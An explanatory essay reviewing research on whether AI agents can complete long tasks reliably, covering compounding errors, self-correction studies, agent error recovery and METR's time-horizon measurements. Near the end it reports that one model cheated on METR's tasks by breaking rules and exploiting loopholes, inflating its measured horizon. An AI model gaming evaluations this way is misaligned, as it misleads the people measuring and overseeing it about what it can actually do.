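The researchers first tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so the model's accuracy must have declined.

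The researchers also measured accuracy turn by turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Counting wrong totals instead would have exaggerated the decline, because a single slip makes every later total wrong. Accuracy still fell as the turns went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate was wrong. A rising error rate makes long tasks even more likely to fail than LeCun's argument implies.

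Larger models got through more steps before failing, although the smaller ones could already do a single step. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when they did each separately. The errors came from doing both while keeping a running total.

### Models that copy their own mistakes

The decline had two likely causes. Models might get worse because the text in front of them gets longer, or because that text contains their own errors.

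To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The text was the same length each time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

When the history contained no errors, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of arithmetic errors is another error.

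Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

This is strong evidence that errors are not independent, at least for models of this type. It also resembles the chess example LeCun's defender gave, where one false statement makes the next more likely.

Several obvious remedies did poorly. The researchers told models to recheck the total at every turn, which helped the Gemma3 models early on but filled up their context windows sooner. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Showing the model only its most recent turns, so that fewer old mistakes were in view, did help. A scaffold can do this with a few lines of code. It worked here because continuing the sum requires only the latest total, but most real tasks require more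 of the earlier context.

### What reasoning models changed

The effect disappeared in reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned on the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its habit of continuing whatever text it sees. The setup also deleted the model's earlier reasoning after each turn, so it started each turn more or less afresh. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step in writing did not have the same benefit, as they still copied their mistakes.

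Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers looked for the largest number of words that a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without any written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six. These were the results for reasoning models in 2025:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
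| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the error rate were the same at every step and no error could be corrected, an 80% success rate over 2,176 steps would mean about one error in 9,800 steps, and the same success rate over 432 steps would mean about one in 1,900. Both models would score above 99.9% on a test of single steps, and hardly anybody would notice the difference.

The experiment leaves out the tools that agents normally have. An agent with a command shell could write a short program to add up the numbers without arithmetic errors. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that tools can do some of the work, but point out that a model also has to be reliable to call the right tools, and that not all reasoning can be written as a program.

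How the model keeps its records matters even without a program. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that a counter, which the model wrote down and increased by one at each step, remained reliable where the running sum had failed. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because adding one is much easier than looking up a two-digit number and adding it. But it does mean there is no single error rate per step to put into LeCun's formula.

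### Are reasoning models really immune?

In general, small errors probably do not compound until long tasks fail. However, *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier errors can hurt later attempts. It gave reasoning models a difficult problem and a failed attempt at it, told them to check the attempt, and asked for a new solution. Across 11 models and eight kinds of task, the failed attempts typically reduced scores by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of hard competition problems from 2024, Qwen3-32B dropped from 65% to 41% when shown one failed attempt and to 30% when shown two.

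In a number puzzle whose solutions are easy to compare, the new answers were also closer in structure to the failed attempt than answers written from scratch were. The models followed the failed attempt's approach without copying it word for word.

This doesn't refute the running-sum result, because the old errors in that task belonged to earlier turns and a model could add the next number without studying them. Here, the model was instructed to read a complete, plausible but incorrect attempt at the same problem it had to solve. An agent debugging a program is often in a similar position, with its own failed repairs in its context.

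The strongest models' scores fell much less. On the same competition problems, GPT-5 fell from 88.75% to 88.13% with one failed attempt and 86.25% with two, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.75% with one and fell to 95% with two. The set contained only ten problems, so these small differences mean little. Cheng and colleagues tested these two models only on competition mathematics, which the models already handled well, and the results may not carry over to messier work.

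### Errors in longer agent tasks

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning outside their own experiment, in annotated agent failures from three benchmarks. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store. These percentages are rough because, as they admit, it is hard to say which steps are correct in these tasks.

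More recent tests give conflicting results about the shape of the decline. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) defends the compounding formula for agents in business use, but also reports that the hazard accelerates within a run. The formula requires a constant hazard, so both can't be exactly true. If the hazard does accelerate, the formula overestimates success on long tasks.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts about 33% on tasks four times as long, but it managed only 22.2%. The paper suggests that an agent tends to stick with a wrong tool call or hypothesis, as self-conditioning would predict.

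By contrast, the average success rate over all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, but was 52.1% on very long ones. Under LeCun's formula, it should have kept falling. Three of the models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, still succeeded on at least 79% of the very long tasks.

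## Can models notice and repair their own mistakes?

An agent can stay on track through a long task only if it repairs some of its mistakes. Skeptics say models are bad at this.

To repair a mistake, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error and fix it. It may suspect that a program is broken but blame the wrong line, or find the faulty line but rewrite it incorrectly.

The source of the evidence for a mistake also matters. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer with no new information from outside. With external feedback, it receives outside information about the answer, such as a failing test, an error message or a person's comments. Most of the discouraging results concern intrinsic self-correction, but agents spend much of their time reading external feedback.

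### When does a second look help?

Revision can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a) × f − a × s

and revision helps only if this is positive.

A model that is right 90% of the time might fix 17% of its errors and spoil 3% of its correct answers. On 1,000 questions, it would fix 17 of its 100 wrong answers and spoil 27 of its 900 right ones, leaving 890 right. Its accuracy would fall by one percentage point, even though it is more than five times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

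The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. With the same two rates, a model that starts at 50% gains seven points. A model that starts at 99% gains only if its fixing rate is more than 99 times its spoiling rate. If both rates stayed constant over many rounds, accuracy would settle at f ÷ (f + s), which is 85% here, wherever it started. (The recovery model in the previous section has the same form.) Telling a strong model to check its work repeatedly can therefore lower its accuracy.

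### Where the pessimism comes from

The best-known negative result is by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review included. They did this for up to two rounds on GSM8K (grade-school math problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (this time without access to Wikipedia).

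For comparison, they also ran a version in which an answer key stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
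| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

No model improved without the answer key. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA probably fell so far because the wrong options in that test look plausible, so a request to look for problems pushed the model towards another option. After one revision, Llama-2's score on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on the wording of the request.

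Some of the smaller drops mean little. GPT-4 and Llama-2 answered only 200 questions per benchmark (100 for HotpotQA), so GPT-4-Turbo's loss of 1.5 points on GSM8K amounts to three questions.

The answer-key column explains why earlier papers were so optimistic. Several of them used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so revision could never spoil a right answer. Another put better instructions in the revision prompt than in the original one, and revision raised the score on its writing task from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues moved the full instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

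In their 2026 survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues still report Huang and colleagues' conclusion that intrinsic self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning. But Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and newer experiments test separately the abilities that theirs combined.

### Do better models fix fewer of their errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, collected their wrong answers, and tested separately whether the models could detect the errors and whether they could fix them.

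| Model | Right at first | Errors | Detected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |

Claude fixed more errors than it detected. This is possible because a model can solve a problem again and get it right without identifying its first answer as wrong.

Li also asked each model to locate its error and then used that location as a hint. GPT-3.5 and Claude did worse with the hint, presumably because they often pointed to the wrong step. According to the abstract, hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek fixed eight of its 30 errors with a hint and five without.

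Li calls the low figure for DeepSeek an "accuracy-correction paradox" because DeepSeek, the most accurate model, fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests this happens because strong models make deeper errors, such as misunderstanding a problem, while weak ones make arithmetic slips.

The evidence for a paradox is weak. DeepSeek fixed five of 30 errors, and the confidence interval, from 6% to 35%, includes the rates of both other models. A more basic flaw is that each model tried to fix only its own errors, so the three were working on different problems.

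Suppose a weak model gets 100 easy problems and 20 hard ones wrong, then fixes 30% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, or 31 of 120 (26%). A strong model gets only the 20 hard problems wrong and fixes three of them (15%). The strong model looks worse at fixing errors overall, even though it fixes hard problems at three times the weak model's rate.

A fair test gives every model the same errors. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with seven open models in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They took the first 100 tokens of a solution and had another model insert a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point or a division sign in place of a multiplication sign. Each model then continued the text as if it had written the opening itself.

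In one problem, Eliza earned 1.2 times her usual wage for overtime, but the altered opening changed this to 1.5 times. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated the wrong overtime wage, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2, not 1.5, and recalculated it.

On GSM8K, Command R7B, a small model, solved 88.0% of the problems normally but only 8.8% when it continued the shared damaged openings. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 46.4%, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 87.0%. The strongest model recovered best, which is the opposite of Li's result.

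However, reasoning training was not always enough for a model to repair mistakes. QwQ 32B, also a reasoning model, solved 66.4% of problems when it had written the damaged opening itself, but 24.0% when another model had written it.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that inserted mistakes may be easier to catch than natural ones. The inserted 1.5 in Eliza's problem contradicted a number in the question. A model that misreads a question has no such contradiction to notice, because the misreading was already plausible to it.

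There is also some evidence on natural errors. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, told five models which of their answers on a mathematics test were wrong, without giving the right ones. Each question had four choices, so a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek R1 fixed 41.3% of its errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B fixed about 17%, much worse than guessing. R1 had the highest initial accuracy, 94.8%, so its errors were probably on the hardest questions, yet it still fixed the largest share. Li's paradox most likely results from comparing models on different problems.

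### Models are easier on themselves

Some models can correct a mistake in a user's message but often fail to correct the same mistake in their own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors in either the user's message or the model's unfinished answer. It measured the "blind spot" as the relative drop in accuracy when the error was in the model's answer, so a fall from 80% to 28% would be a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

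Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Ordinary collections of example answers rarely contain phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", because people seldom write down their false starts, while text from reasoning models contains many. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

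But these were inserted errors. When Tsui took natural errors that models had left uncorrected and showed them to the same models as someone else's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot explains some failures to self-correct, but apparently not most.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in an agent's message history, where a label marks each message as coming from the user, a tool, the system or the model. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's own reasoning and told it to audit its work. Then they repeated the claim, word for word, under an outside label. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, the best outside label made the model significantly more likely to reject the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the false arithmetic in its own reasoning,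 but rejected it 86.7% of the time when it appeared as a stored memory.

A scaffold controls the labels, so it could easily present a model's draft as someone else's work, but this would help less than the rejection rates suggest. Those rates count only explicit rejections of the claim, and the model's final answers hardly improved, because it had often worked out the right answer without commenting on the mistake. The researchers also tested only 30 tasks per combination, and picked ones where the model had failed to correct itself unprompted. In a small check, DeepSeek R1 rejected the claim every time under every label, so reasoning models may not need the relabeling.

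### Answers that are easy to check

If poor checking is the bottleneck, intrinsic self-correction should work better on tasks where checking is easy. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SAT problems, which ask for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values can be very hard to find, but they are easy to check by putting them into the formula. The other tests included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

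The columns for fixed and spoiled answers give percentages of all questions, so the difference between them is the change in accuracy, apart from rounding:

| Model and test | Fixed | Spoiled | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 32.5 | 2.1 | 34.6% → 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 17.9 | 0.0 | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0% → 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 12.75 | 13.25 | 35.0% → 34.5% |
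| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 10.6 | 9.3 | 34.2% → 35.4% |

On SAT, the models fixed many wrong answers and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. On the BBEH questions, Claude Haiku fixed about 20% of its wrong answers but changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. In Codenames, a word-association game with no single right answer, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, which lowered its score.

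These results refute the claim that models can't self-correct at all without feedback. They are weaker evidence that rereading an answer is a good use of computation, because Stav and colleagues didn't compare it with answering several times and taking a majority vote. Huang and colleagues made that comparison for debates among copies of GPT-3.5. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and majority voting scored 88.2%.

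Tao and colleagues had people and models answer a question, then see the earlier answer again and change it if they wanted. On the mathematics test, people improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average, while GPT-4o fell from 80.1% to 78.7%. When guessing the star rating that went with a film review, people reduced their squared error by 18%, while all five models got worse. Two newer models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, also lost about a point or less on the mathematics test.

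The study also compared revising with answering from scratch. Across five models and three tasks, revising was significantly better in one case, significantly worse in six, and about the same in eight. Part of the harm came from the prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with an earlier annotator. A more neutral prompt, which asked the model to revise only after finding a specific error, reduced the harm on film reviews but didn't eliminate it.

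Tao and colleagues explain all this with a general principle that revision without outside information can't reduce uncertainty about the answer. This can't be right as stated, because the people in their study also had no outside information, and they improved. A SAT formula already determines which answers are correct, so a model can get closer to a correct answer by calculating for longer. The limit is whether a model can check an answer better than it could produce it, which depends heavily on the task.

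### What a failed test adds

In the ValueError example, the error report showed that there was a mistake and roughly where it was, so the model mainly had to fix it.

A test also protects correct work. If the program passes, the agent can leave it alone, so the spoiling rate s falls towards zero, where any fixing rate above zero raises accuracy. With a perfect test, the model that was right 90% of the time and fixed 17% of its errors would rise to 91.7% after one round of repairs instead of falling to 89%. If every round had the same independent chance of fixing an error, it would reach 96% after five rounds.

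This is what the answer key did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Huang and colleagues reasonably dismissed those scores as unrealistic, because someone who already has the answer to a math problem doesn't need a model to solve it. In programming, however, a developer can write a test for a program that doesn't exist yet, and a compiler can report errors in code it could never have written. Searching through many attempts with a verifier, a method covered later, also relies on solutions being easier to check than to produce.

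Feedback doesn't guarantee a repair, though. When Mistral Large received reliable feedback on which of its answers were wrong, it fixed only about one in six of them.

### How often do agents recover?

Researchers have begun to count errors and recoveries in real agent runs. *LH-Bench* (2026) examined 96 runs in which commercial coding agents turned visual designs into working web pages. The agents recovered from 70.3% of 590 errors:

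| Agent | Errors | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 152 | 71.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 273 | 74.0% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 165 | 63.6% |

Recovery depended far more on the type of feedback than on the choice of agent. Agents recovered from over 85% of errors that came with a structured, compiler-style message, but from only 17% of those indicated by an ambiguous configuration signal.

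About 71% of the errors in that study were failed tool calls, such as timeouts and missing files, which are obvious when they happen. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) included less obvious mistakes. In one run, an agent booking a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, recognized the problem one step later, and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

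Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop and browser tasks and from 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps. These percentages cover whole runs, so they aren't the per-step recovery rate from the previous section. But they suggest that a single rate is too simple, since agents fix many errors almost immediately and never fix many others.

Recovery improved between model generations. On tasks where all the models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from only 18.74% of its faulty steps when using tools.

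Fixing only some of their errors did little to help agents finish a task. Duan and colleagues found that agents finished 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18.0% of those in which they fixed some, and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none. Task difficulty probably explains part of the higher rate for full repair, because easier tasks are easier to finish and their errors are easier to fix.

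Comparable figures for the newest models are scarce. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports how often agents completed a robot-planning task despite an execution error, such as badly formed code. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 48 of 105 cases and Gemini 4 Argon in 16 of 28. In one task, Opus 5.5's code failed twice before the robot had done anything, but the model then excavated several sites, read the age of each artifact and put a flag at the oldest site.

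Temporary tool failures seldom make agents give up. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) made coding agents' tools fail for two calls and then work again, and the agents still passed hidden tests in about 60% of runs. When they could escalate the problem instead of continuing, they did so in only 10 of 816 runs. All ten failed, although a repair was still possible.

### When nothing reports the mistake

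Current agents are far less impressive when their errors produce no message. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten coding agents had to build 73 software features in stages. For example, one agent had to write a function that starts a job, then one that also waits for the job to finish, and then support for uploaded files. Hidden tests checked each stage, but the agent never saw the results, and each stage built on the code it had already written.

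The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but 28.5% of complete features. For the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, the rates were 83.6% and 49.3%. Agents met a stage's new requirements 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage, compared with 22.6% after failing it. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents could run their own tests throughout, but these tests rarely covered earlier stages.

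An agent's own tests can also mislead it, because a model that misunderstands a requirement is likely to write a test with the same misunderstanding. *TensorBench* (2026) tested coding agents on a framework for numerical computing and found that 68.6% of Claude 4.7's failed attempts passed at least 90% of the tests the agent had written. Running such tests gives the agent external feedback in a technical sense, but the agent is still checking its work against its own understanding of the requirement.

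Timing also matters, because a test at the end of a task can detect a mistake that the agent can no longer practically undo. *Failure as a Process* (2026) looked for the point in each run after which coding agents could no longer recover. Before that point, 92% of successful runs had responded to at least one error signal, compared with 37% of failed runs. Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after that point, and most of the others continued long after success had become impossible.

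Poor wording can make an error message useless to an agent. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) gave five OpenAI models, up to GPT-6 Astra, several versions of the message for the same failed tool call. One version was just "Operation failed." An agent that has reached a rate limit needs only to repeat the call, but it can't learn that from this message. Messages written for developers hurt the most capable agents most, and developers can fix this without changing the model.

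Agent scaffolds often use a second model as a reviewer when tests are missing, but *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that even the newest models were poor judges of the work they were shown. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 92.2% of correct work and 77.0% of incorrect work. GPT-6 Astra was stricter, but it could barely tell the two apart, accepting 41.6% of correct work and 40.4% of incorrect work. An agent that rewrote everything Astra rejected would risk breaking more than half of its correct work.

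## How long are the tasks agents complete, and how reliably?

Agents that miss so many of their silent mistakes should have trouble with long tasks, and skeptics say that agents still complete only short tasks reliably. How short depends on how one measures a task and how often the agent has to succeed. Most of the evidence uses METR's measure, the time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

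METR first times people on the tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks its results. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, which is to write code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies without handling any payment twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the average human time in METR's data is 23 hours and 37 minutes.

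METR sets a task's length by taking the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time its own testers took.

Next, METR puts a model in a scaffold, using a small set of practice tasks to choose the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then it runs the agent six times on every task in a separate test set, with a limit on tokens and time. The tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, and human reviewers look at runs that may involve cheating.

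Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ T)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, T is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the success rate is one half), and b controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t ÷ T)ᵇ equals one quarter.

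*tdko's Shortform*, by the forum user tdo (2025), reported that when METR first measured GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. These two points determine the curve, with b at about 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks, so an agent can still succeed at tasks longer than its 50% horizon.

The hours in these figures measure how long the work takes a person, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones would understand.

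### From four minutes to at least 16 hours

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several well-known models as they stood in April 2026. The last row is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
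| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, which means it doubled about every 4.7 months.

METR's estimates of how long time horizons take to double have become shorter. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), also from METR, put the possible faster rate at a doubling every four months. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. In a note from METR (2026), one of the original authors wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled about every three and a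 half months.

Figures from different dates don't belong in a single series, though. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first tested it, but 3 hours in Lee's list. Between the two figures, METR changed the tasks and then corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves.

The mistake concerned regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. METR (2026) explained in March that fixing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The January estimate of an 89-day doubling time came before the fix, so it probably overstates growth slightly. But a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at that rate.

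An independent analysis of METR's data suggests the trend is fairly solid but the individual horizons are less so. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than they should have been, by as much as individuals differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

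This puts a rough limit on one criticism in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. A 2.3-fold error would be serious for anyone who wanted to know what an agent can do now, but if the horizon doubles every four months, the error would change the date at which agents reach a given horizon by about five months.

The trend itself could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Those tasks would then take an ordinary professional longer than METR's figures suggest, and its estimates of recent horizons would be too low.

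Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. He analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

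Much of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 falls in this easy stretch, so Fithian's result is a good reason to discount that part of the trend. The result makes the progress since then, from 40 minutes to 12 hours, more impressive, because that progress falls outside the easy stretch.

### Is a 50% success rate worth anything?

Marcus thinks METR's project rests on a flawed premise. He finds it strange to define a problem's difficulty by how long people take to solve it, and then to rate an AI system by the length of the problems it solves half the time.

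The complaint about using a 50% success rate is fair when deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a job. At an 80% success rate, the horizons are much shorter. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as 4 hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If so, requiring 80% reliability mostly delays each milestone. When the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it is two doublings behind, or about eight months if horizons double every four months.

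A comment on tdo's post shows how quickly the 80% figures have moved. The commenter thought that GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against a forecast of 4 hours by the end of 2025, and couldn't see how any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon. Naam's figure has Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026. The forecast may have been too early, but it wasn't early by much. (METR had changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.)

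A 99% horizon would interest an employer more, but METR doesn't report one. METR says it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. Broken tasks would also matter far more. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a mistake in its tests, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. That is plausible but not yet shown, and the fitted curves discussed earlier give very different 99% horizons for the same agent.

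A 50% success rate can also mean either that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest. METR found that GPT-5 was between these two cases. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the remaining third.

So GPT-5 was reliable on some two-hour tasks, at least over METR's handful of runs, but it is hard for a user to know in advance which ones. The same pattern limits the benefit of repeated attempts. If the agent had a 50% chance on every task, five independent attempts and a perfect verifier would raise the success rate from 50% to 97%. With GPT-5's mixture, assuming a 50% chance on each task in the third with mixed results, they would raise it only to about 66%, because more attempts don't help with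 tasks that the agent always fails.

### Where the measurement breaks down

METR can measure a model only if some of its tasks are too hard for that model, and it has few such tasks left. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 31 are at least eight hours long, and METR has measured human times for only five of those. In February, METR (2026) described the expanded suite as already nearly saturated.

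In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors defended the small number of tasks, saying the team had made roughly the fewest that would give acceptable error bars. That was reasonable when the best models had horizons of an hour or two, but it left little room to measure the models that came later.

METR's estimates have become more uncertain as time horizons have grown. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR estimated 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five. For Claude Opus 4.6, the range is 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed that the staff mean it when they call the estimate "extremely noisy". METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable, so it gives only a lower bound for Mythos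 Preview.

Even the lower end became hard to interpret with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work.

METR normally counts such runs as failures. It also tried counting them as successes and leaving them out, and R&D World gives all three results:

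| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that leaving out the runs also discards data from some of the most informative tasks. That is why the middle estimate has an extremely wide range. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

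Whether to count cheating as failure depends on the question. Someone who wants working software should count it, and by that standard Sol did about as well as Opus 4.6. The choice is less obvious for the argument about optimization power, because an agent that finds an unintended route to a high score has still pushed the outcome towards the target that METR's program was checking. Such an agent may be a strong optimizer even if it does the intended work badly, although some loopholes take little skill to find.

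### Tidy tasks and untidy ones

All these results come from well-specified tasks with a clear finish. METR says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate a job, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The human times come from people who knew little about the project beforehand. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, so a two-hour task may take an experienced member of the team much less time.

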